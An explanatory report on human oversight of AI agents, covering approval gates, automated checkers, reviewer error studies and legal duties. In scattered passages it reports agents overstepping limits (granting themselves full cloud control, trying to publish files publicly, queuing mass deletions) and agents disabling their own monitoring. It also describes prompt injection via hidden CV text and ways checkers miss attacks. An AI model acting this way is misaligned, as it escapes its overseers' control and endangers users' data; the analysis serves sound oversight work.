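Where no law prescribes oversight, supervision depends on the agent's built-in settings and any limits the company adds. Most of the methods are not new. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI recommended several of them in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), including human approval for some actions, automatic monitoring by a second AI system and a reliable way to turn an agent off. The main change since then is that people do much less of the approving themselves.

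### Ranking actions by the harm they could do

A company that wants people to check only some of an agent's actions has to decide which ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a scale from 0 to 10 for harm done by its coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The score depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how far the damage spreads.

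Claude Code also checks the destination before uploading code, because code that a team routinely uploads to its private store would be leaked if it went to a public site.

The risk of granting authority is easier to overlook, because the grant itself does no immediate damage. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, but Claude chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Anyone with that role could have deleted almost anything in the account. Companies should therefore treat a grant of authority as seriously as the worst action it allows.

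For the hiring agent, an employer concerned with its own risks might rank the actions like this:

| Action | What affects the risk | Reasonable control |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise an application | Easy to redo, and stays inside the company | Check a sample afterwards |
| Book an interview | Easy to move, but the candidate sees it | Allow within working hours |
| Buy a €300 job advert | Costs money | Allow up to a monthly limit |
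| Email a rejection | Nobody can unsend it | Approval gate |
| Send applicants' files to a new supplier | Sensitive data leaves the company | Approval gate or ban |
| Give itself access to payroll | Adds authority the job doesn't need | Ban |

One bad factor is enough to put an action near the bottom of this table. For example, sending 400 applications to the wrong address costs nothing, but the employer can't get them back. Averaging the factors would place this action too high.

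Ranking actions one at a time can also miss abilities that are reasonable separately but dangerous in combination. The hiring agent reads documents from strangers, holds other applicants' personal data and can send email. An applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV telling the agent to forward everyone else's files. Planting instructions in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection.

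Once a company has ranked the actions, it can choose among eight methods:

| Method | Trigger | What the person sees | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | A new task | The steps the agent proposes | The agent starts or revises the plan |
| Approval gate | An action on a list | The proposed email, purchase or command | The action goes ahead or doesn't |
| Allow-list or limit | An action outside it | A request, or a notice that the software blocked it | The person permits the action or the agent does without |
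| Automated checker | An action that would otherwise wait for a person | Only the cases the checker refers | The agent continues or tries a safer way |
| Live monitoring | Something looks wrong to the person watching | A running record of the work | The person redirects the agent |
| Request for help | The agent's own uncertainty | A question | The agent waits for an answer |
| Stop control | A fault affecting many actions | An alarm, or the damage itself | The whole system halts |
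| Log review | A date, an alert or a complaint | A record of finished work | Staff correct mistakes and change the rules |

### Approving plans and single actions

Plan approval lets users change an agent's course when doing so is easiest, and they seem to use it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The size of this gap doesn't show how much more carefully they read plans, because a user may reject a sensible plan just to add a feature, and most single actions are harmless.

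People can also approve a plan without knowing what the agent will do when a step fails. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Someone reviewing the plan beforehand would have been unlikely to foresee that step.

Approval gates deal with this by stopping the agent at the action itself. OpenAI's consumer agents, called dots, can shop for their users, and OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card, and approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The agent never receives the card details, so it can't use them to pay somewhere else. In December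 2025, Google described similar gates for its Chrome browser agent, which was meant to pause before making purchases or payments, sending messages, or signing in with a saved password.

Some companies also have a person approve an agent's messages before they are sent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured Claude Code not to approve emails or Slack messages automatically. He didn't want Claude to act on his behalf when he was communicating with another person. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, also reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

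Requiring approval for purchases is practical because most people buy only a few things a day, but programming agents can ask for permission hundreds of times. Under the old default in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, even a simple network request had to wait for the user's approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some users responded by turning the restrictions off, some by writing rules that allowed far too much, and others by approving commands they didn't fully understand.

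This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak report the same problem at Cursor, which makes another coding agent, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions, and Anthropic suspects that many click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't confirm this suspicion, because a careful reviewer would also approve most harmless commands. Tests with planted errors give a better idea of what reviewers miss.

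A company can instead require approval only once the agent has finished its work. When GitHub launched its coding agent in 2025, a developer had to approve each change the agent proposed before it became part of the product. If a project required independent approval, the developer who had assigned the task couldn't give it. Reviewing only the finished work saves the reviewer from judging each step, but it works only if the steps themselves do no harm.

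### Limits and automated checkers

Allow-lists let agents take routine actions without asking a person each time. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace where it can edit certain files and run commands but normally can't reach the internet. Users can allow particular commands to run outside it. *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, recommends narrow rules, such as one for the command that runs a project's tests. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" limits very little, because a Python program can do almost anything.

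By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created their own allow-rules for commands. Some of these rules permitted every command, and many more permitted anything run through a language such as Python. Trębacz and colleagues found one settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its safety checks turned off.

Spending limits are simpler, as long as they cap the total and not just each order.

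In 2026 AI companies began to hand most approval prompts to a second AI system. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked the user before every file change and command. Since 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used an automated checker by default, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI released its own version, Auto-review, in April.

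Auto-review starts when Codex requests permission to act outside its sandbox. A separate reviewing agent receives a shortened transcript and the exact request, but not Codex's private reasoning, and returns a decision with reasons. If the reviewer refuses, Codex must find a materially safer way or ask the user, and its instructions forbid it from reaching the same result through a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end Codex's turn. The user can allow a refused action once, but the reviewer can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

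Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, where nobody reviewed them. The checker approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. It therefore interrupted the user three times instead of 720, but no person saw the 713 approved actions before they happened.

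Companies can still reserve some actions for humans. Claude Code's checker should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do so must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. This comes close to a mandatory gate, since the rule applies however confident the checker is.

Checkers make mistakes too. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review missed about one in ten invented cases where the agent did something harmful that the user hadn't asked for. Anthropic's checker let through 11% of the dangerous commands in one test, although human testers let through far more. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that the checker was better than constant prompts but was less impressed that it still let through 11% of dangerous commands.

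The results for prompt injection look better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with the checker on, while 42 succeeded against an OpenAI model using Auto-review. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

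Ten attempts at one scenario also provide less evidence than ten different scenarios would. If we count only the 72 scenarios, a common statistical rule gives an upper limit of about 4% (3 ÷ 72) for the true success rate. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack that he thought would be hard to stop. In his example, a software package includes instructions for the agent to download files using a malicious tool. The command looks like an ordinary part of the work, so the checker would probably allow it.

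Developers can partly choose how much information a checker gets. Google gave the checker for Chrome's agent only a description of each proposed action, so that text on a malicious web page couldn't influence it. This also gives the checker less context for judging whether the action makes sense. Auto-review gets more context, but it runs only when Codex asks to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

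### Watching, asking and stopping

People who supervise an agent interrupt it mostly for ordinary reasons. In Anthropic's study of how people use agents, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous actions people catch.

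Live monitoring also requires someone to be there. The engineer at Nuro runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. and left it working until 5 a.m. One researcher quoted in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) said agents produce too much activity for people to realistically monitor without more AI.

Agents can reduce this burden by stopping for help. Claude Code stops with a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Only some of these stops concern safety. 35% were for the user to choose between approaches, 12% were to get a password or other access, and 11% were to get approval before acting.

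An agent can only ask about a problem it has detected. The hiring agent that left two years abroad out of a summary hadn't detected one, so the recruiter would have received a confident, well-written, but inaccurate account of the candidate's career. Anthropic cautions that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. A company therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's uncertainty to trigger human review of an action the company has ranked as serious.

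A stop control is for faults that are already spreading. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users can pause their dot at any time. Pausing helps if they notice the fault quickly, but that is difficult when software acts at machine speed, as trading firms discovered before they automated their limits. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A checker caught the commands before they ran. A person who waited to see the effects before pressing stop would have been too late to save some of the work.

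Reviewing logs afterwards is slower still, but it can reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single action. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI has had a model grade agent sessions within 30 minutes and alert staff to anomalies. That is too late to recall an email the agent has sent, but soon enough to stop it from sending many more. Logs also help a company adjust its limits. If the checker keeps reviewing the same harmless request, OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox so that the request no longer needs review.

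Software companies can supervise agents more easily because they can test the finished work by running it. Nuro's overnight agents leave proposed code changes for engineers to review in the morning. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. In hiring, recruiters can't test an agent's summary by running it, so they have to compare it with the application.

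### How people use these controls

Anthropic's study remains the most detailed account of how people supervise agents. It found that experienced users shifted from approving actions to interrupting the agent, and that Claude Code's longest stretches of work without a pause were getting longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds.

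Across Anthropic's wider sample of tool calls, people had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower on complex tasks partly because they have too many steps for anyone to approve individually. Anthropic also suspects that experienced users, who give agents more independence, assign more of the complex tasks.

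People can intervene less often without the work getting worse. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These staff knew the product unusually well, so other companies may not see the same result.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The automated checker therefore replaced careful human approval in some sessions and no approval in others, and whether it made agents safer depends partly on which it replaced.

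Anthropic's evidence on that question comes from sessions in May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. Some of the difference may come from the work rather than the method of approval, because users chose their own mode and some switch to manual approval when the work is risky. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto does so whenever he works on live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends reviewing such changes personally.

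Other companies publish less. Auto-review accounted for most of OpenAI staff's use of the Codex desktop app by April 2026, measured by the amount of text processed. Supervision seems to have been closer outside the AI developers. Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey of practitioners found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people. About two-thirds took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, though that proportion may have changed considerably since then.

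Anthropic concludes from its data that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. This is convincing for programming, where users can test the result and undo most mistakes. The conclusion is much weaker for an agent that rejects job applicants, because Anthropic's best data come from programmers and the company also sells the agents.

### What voluntary frameworks ask for

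Governments and standards bodies have published guidance that companies can adopt voluntarily. Singapore's is the most specific about agents. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the first framework designed for agents that plan and act by themselves.

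Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should also define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. Examples include irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions, high-stakes decisions, and behaviour unusual for the agent. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. An employer could use this list to decide that the hiring agent needs approval before sending a rejection.

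The older frameworks are more general because they cover all AI systems. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, asks organisations to define and document how people will oversee a system, and to make someone responsible for switching it off if it behaves in unintended ways. It doesn't identify which actions need approval.

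ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. Its guidance suggests having human reviewers with the authority to override a system's output. Companies can be certified as meeting the standard, and vendors advertise this. The certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will stop before making a payment.

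Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026 sets out how its own models should behave. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control above finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it.

Of the four, only Singapore's framework gives companies much help in choosing which actions to escalate to a person. None sets a threshold of risk or uncertainty above which a case must go to a person, so each company still has to set its own.

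### Controls that do not need the agent's cooperation

Microsoft's draft would work only to the extent that its models follow it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A company should therefore choose controls that still work if the agent ignores its instructions.

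Companies can run an agent's controls on systems that the agent can't change. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines a sandbox, a separate reviewer, trusted control services, a separate identity for each agent and monitoring of the agent's actions. The separate identity lets a company withdraw one agent's access without locking out the employee the agent works for.

The employer with the hiring agent could have its mail server hold every rejection email until a recruiter approves it. The agent's account should also have no permission to raise its spending limit, edit its log or disable the stop control. Telling the agent to follow these restrictions is still worthwhile, since it will usually comply, but the employer shouldn't count that instruction as a control.

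Willison would go further and keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm if someone misled them. This is less convenient for the employer. An agent that can't open payroll records can't check whether a candidate's salary request fits the team's budget, so a recruiter has to. But the agent also can't leak those records, whatever instructions an applicant hides in a CV.

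## How well human reviewers catch errors

Requiring a recruiter to approve every rejection email before it is sent protects applicants only if the recruiter notices the unjustified rejections. A recruiter can make two kinds of mistake: approving a bad rejection or overruling a good one. Researchers have tested people for both, at first with software that gives advice about a person and more recently with agents. Reviewers catch some errors but miss many, and they are often confident in their decisions when they miss one.

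### Decisions about people

The best-known critique of human oversight is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared them with research on how people use such tools. Green concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for.

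Some of this research found that reviewers trusted automated systems too much. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Other studies found that reviewers did harm by disagreeing with the system. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. These judges had the real influence on results that European regulators look for, but Green's evidence suggests that they often used it badly.

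Green surveyed policies and did not pool the experiments, so the article gives no average rate at which reviewers catch errors. It is also mostly about scoring tools.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that is closer to the hiring agent. In summer 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

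Of the professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 saw ratings from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 saw ratings from an AI that used both, favouring men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as much as others followed the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

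Participants absorbed some of the AI's bias even though they ignored much of its advice, so blind obedience doesn't explain these results. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow software's advice "algorithm aversion". Most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time.

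The experiment tested whether overseers correct a biased recommendation, not whether they find factual mistakes. Participants saw six facts about each applicant and had no CV to check them against, so they could not have discovered two missing years of work abroad. The result also did not affect anyone's career. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants talked about real workplaces. They tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

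Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. As Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Humanwashing*, people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while combinations did better at creating content. People improved the result when they were better than the AI at the task and made it worse when the AI was better.

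This is a demanding comparison. If a recruiter judges 75% of applicants correctly, an agent 85% and the two together 82%, the meta-analysis would count a loss because the pair did worse than the agent alone, even though it did better than the recruiter alone. The experiments also predate today's agents. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so a reviewer who only repeats the agent's work is now more likely to make the result worse. A reviewer who knows something the agent doesn't could still improve it.

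### Denials in 1.2 seconds

The people in these experiments looked at each case, but reviewers at work may not. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, an American health insurer. The software flagged claims for tests or treatments that Cigna wouldn't pay for given the diagnosis, and company doctors could then sign the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

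At that speed, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 12 full-time doctors work in a year.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and used simple sorting technology, not AI. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. That last point matters, although a patient could still receive an unexpected bill. The 1.2-second figure is an average, so it doesn't show how long a doctor looked at any particular claim. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and Cigna didn't explain in its reply what the doctors' signatures added to the software's decision.

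### Errors in agents' work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks, and its code for another two visibly failed the automatic checks. For the remaining two, its code had a "silent defect", a mistake the checks didn't reveal. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

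| Situation | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a usable result | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First round of three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after participants saw their first results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Task immediately after a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Visible failure, then one correct task, then the silent defect | 1 of 11 (9%) |

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how confident they are is therefore a poor check. Time spent was more informative. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Advanced programmers also did better than beginners, fixing 57% of the defects compared with 17%.

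The last two rows of the table suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but a single correct result relaxes them again. This is weak evidence, because the last row covers only six people, and participants did no better overall on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before. The agent also made mistakes in four of every six tasks, so reviewers at work, who see far fewer errors, may be less alert than the participants were.

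People who check an agent's use of the web have similar trouble. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, using Microsoft's browser agent Magentic-UI. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed.

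The researchers then asked people to judge finished answers using different summaries. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

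The last of the three studies tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Reviewers also doubted correct answers. With a third kind of summary, a written explanation with citations, they caught 52% of the wrong answers but failed to accept 17% of the right ones. A recruiter who performed the same way on 360 rejections, seven of them mistaken, would rescue about four applicants and question about 60 correct rejections. An employer might accept that many extra interviews, but the example shows why an evaluation should count the correct decisions that reviewers question as well as the errors they catch.

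Reviewing a plan before the agent starts has the same weakness. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Depending on their group, people could edit the agent's plan, approve or change each step, do both or do neither. Three of the plans had flaws. Of the people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one.

Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, because people spoiled some good ones. In a task about setting alarms, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the steps. Checking each step clearly helped in only one task, planning a trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit the plan and control the steps got 56% right, compared with 54% when the agent worked alone. The agent ran on GPT-3.5,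 an old and much weaker model, so its error rate does not represent current agents, but people may still be as willing to trust a tidy plan.

The best data on the effect of review volume come from ordinary work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews in which 400 people checked code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient overall.

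But the agents received updates during those months, so Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code got better. The study shows that reviewers approve more and comment less as they gain experience, but it doesn't measure how many more errors they miss, because the data don't show which approved changes contained bugs.

For some actions, people don't agree on what counts as an error. Two careful managers may never agree, for instance, on whether an agent should have emailed a supplier. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compared reviewers' judgements about which of 125 agent actions were risky. Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

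### Automation bias and approval fatigue

People with automation bias may fail to act because the software gave no warning, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. According to research that Green cites, the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify what the software does, so the awareness of the bias that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires may not help much.

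Programmers who accept code because it passed the tests risk accepting errors that the tests missed. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee of correct code. Relying on tests is reasonable if they are thorough. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

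Feedback is the most promising remedy in these experiments. Dissanayake's participants did almost twice as well on silent defects after seeing their first results. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because every participant got feedback between the rounds and there was no comparison group that practised without it. Recruiters rarely get such feedback on the people they reject.

Explanations are less reliable for helping reviewers catch errors. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, and cite evidence that steps like this reduce over-reliance. People may like systems with these steps less, which gives vendors a reason to leave the steps out.

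Approval fatigue, by contrast, comes from the number of requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified this fatigue as a core weakness of approving agents' actions one by one.

Some approval prompts give even an attentive reviewer too little information to catch an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems. A request to run "setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it permits everything the program does. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often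 prompts prevented one.

The obvious remedy is to ask reviewers less often. Anthropic reported that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced its prompts by 84%, a figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* makes a good case for treating a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, but its results on fatigue come from a model, not from tests on people.

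### Whether agents erode reviewers' skills

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, the person gets less practice and gradually loses the skill to recognise mistakes. As the agent improves, the person has to step in less often and is less prepared when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

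Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, training may reward confident summaries over correct work, and the next reviewer will find mistakes even harder to see. They do not show this loop happening in a deployed agent.

Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. Much of the evidence it collects is indirect, such as developers' accounts of feeling distant from their code, or reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Neither measures whether people miss more errors.

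A more direct measurement comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found growths that can become cancerous 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

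Dissanayake and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between experience with agents and the ability to fix silent defects, although with only 36 participants the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It is plausible that agents erode oversight skills, and the Polish result is a reason to take that claim seriously, but it has not been established for recruiters or programmers.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They did not test how much skill this would preserve, and the Polish study did not test a remedy either.

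### Blame without power

People may still blame a reviewer for a bad decision even if the reviewer had only ten seconds per file. Green argues that oversight policies shift responsibility from the managers and vendors who design a system to frontline staff who have little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

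Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which used an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service praised the algorithm for its objectivity and precision. When critics pointed out its limitations, the service described it as only a second opinion for staff to review. The EDPS also warns organisations not to use human involvement to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

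Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the algorithm in writing, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval. This would put responsibility on people who can change the system, but Green has no trial showing how much it would help. The Platform Work Directive offers a narrower remedy by protecting the jobs of staff who override a decision, but it is too new for anyone to know whether those staff will override more wrong decisions.

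### Where review helps

Green also mentions a case in which reviewers did well. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The staff had heard the caller's account, which the score didn't take into account.

Supervising an agent can also help people avoid manipulative designs that they would fall for out of habit. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on 16 websites with such designs, including pre-ticked boxes for sharing personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. People who were supervising avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. For the pre-ticked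 boxes, avoidance rose from 33% when working alone to 80% when supervising.

They did this mostly by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, and they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs than when they worked alone. They also let some requests through. In an earlier test, Operator had paused to ask about creating an account, but only 25% of the people supervising it avoided an unnecessary registration.

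Reviewers seem to do best when they have information that the software lacks, or when something has visibly gone wrong. An applicant's complaint can supply new information and point to the error. Rereading one application alongside a letter about two missing years of work is much easier than looking for unknown mistakes in 360 files. None of these experiments tested appeals, but the easier task is a good reason to expect review on request to find more errors per hour than routine approval.

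Involving a person can also serve purposes other than accuracy. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes research in which people considered humans better than AI at showing empathy and taking individual circumstances into account. Even Green, who doubts that oversight corrects errors, accepts that some decisions need human judgement about ethics and context. If a reviewer hears an applicant's explanation and still confirms the rejection, the applicant has had a chance to answer the case against them and knows who is responsible for the result.

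That benefit depends on the reviewer listening. If a company advertises human review but its reviewers sign denials in batches, people may trust the system more than they should. Routine approval doesn't give applicants a hearing either, even when the recruiter does it carefully, because applicants take no part in it.

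## Where legal duties and voluntary practice diverge

Laws on automated decisions and companies' own controls both call for people to check what software does, but the criteria for what to check differ. The laws start with a decision's effect on a person, such as the loss of a job. Companies usually start with how much damage an action could do and how likely the agent is to be wrong. The table compares Article 22 of the GDPR and its British and American counterparts with the controls companies add voluntarily.

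| | Laws on significant decisions | Voluntary supervision of agents |
|---|---|---|
| What a person reviews | A decision about someone | An action by an agent |
| What triggers the review | A serious effect on that person, however sure the software is | The harm the action could do, or the agent's uncertainty |
| Whom it serves | The person affected | The company, its users and its systems |
| When it happens | Before the decision takes effect, or afterwards if the person asks | Before or during the action, or later in the logs |
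| Who may waive it | Mostly the person affected, by consenting to automation or not asking for a review | The company, and often the individual user |
| What the reviewer must be able to do | Understand the output, weigh other evidence and change the decision | Understand the proposed action, then permit, refuse or stop it |
| What proof remains | Evidence of a real review, such as what the reviewer saw and why they decided as they did | Whatever log the company chooses to keep |

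The laws differ most on waivers. California's hiring exception lets an employer skip human review without the applicant's agreement, whereas the Platform Work Directive prohibits software from suspending a worker even if the worker agrees.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act imposes a legal duty of human oversight, but the duty covers a system as a whole and doesn't entitle anyone to a review.

### Four cases

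Suppose a delivery job requires a driving licence, and an applicant writes that they don't have one. The hiring agent rejects them and estimates a 1% chance that this is a mistake. The employer's escalation threshold is 10%, so the agent passes a case to the recruiter only if the estimated chance of a mistake is higher than that. Nobody reviews the rejection, but it is correct, and the process has worked by the company's own standard.

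In Dublin, the employer may still have broken the law, because Article 22 has no exemption for accurate software. A recruiter must take a meaningful part in the decision unless one of the article's exceptions applies. In London, the applicant can ask for human intervention after the decision. In Denver, the applicant can ask for a human review if one is commercially reasonable. In Los Angeles, an employer that meets the conditions of the hiring exception does not have to involve a person at any stage.

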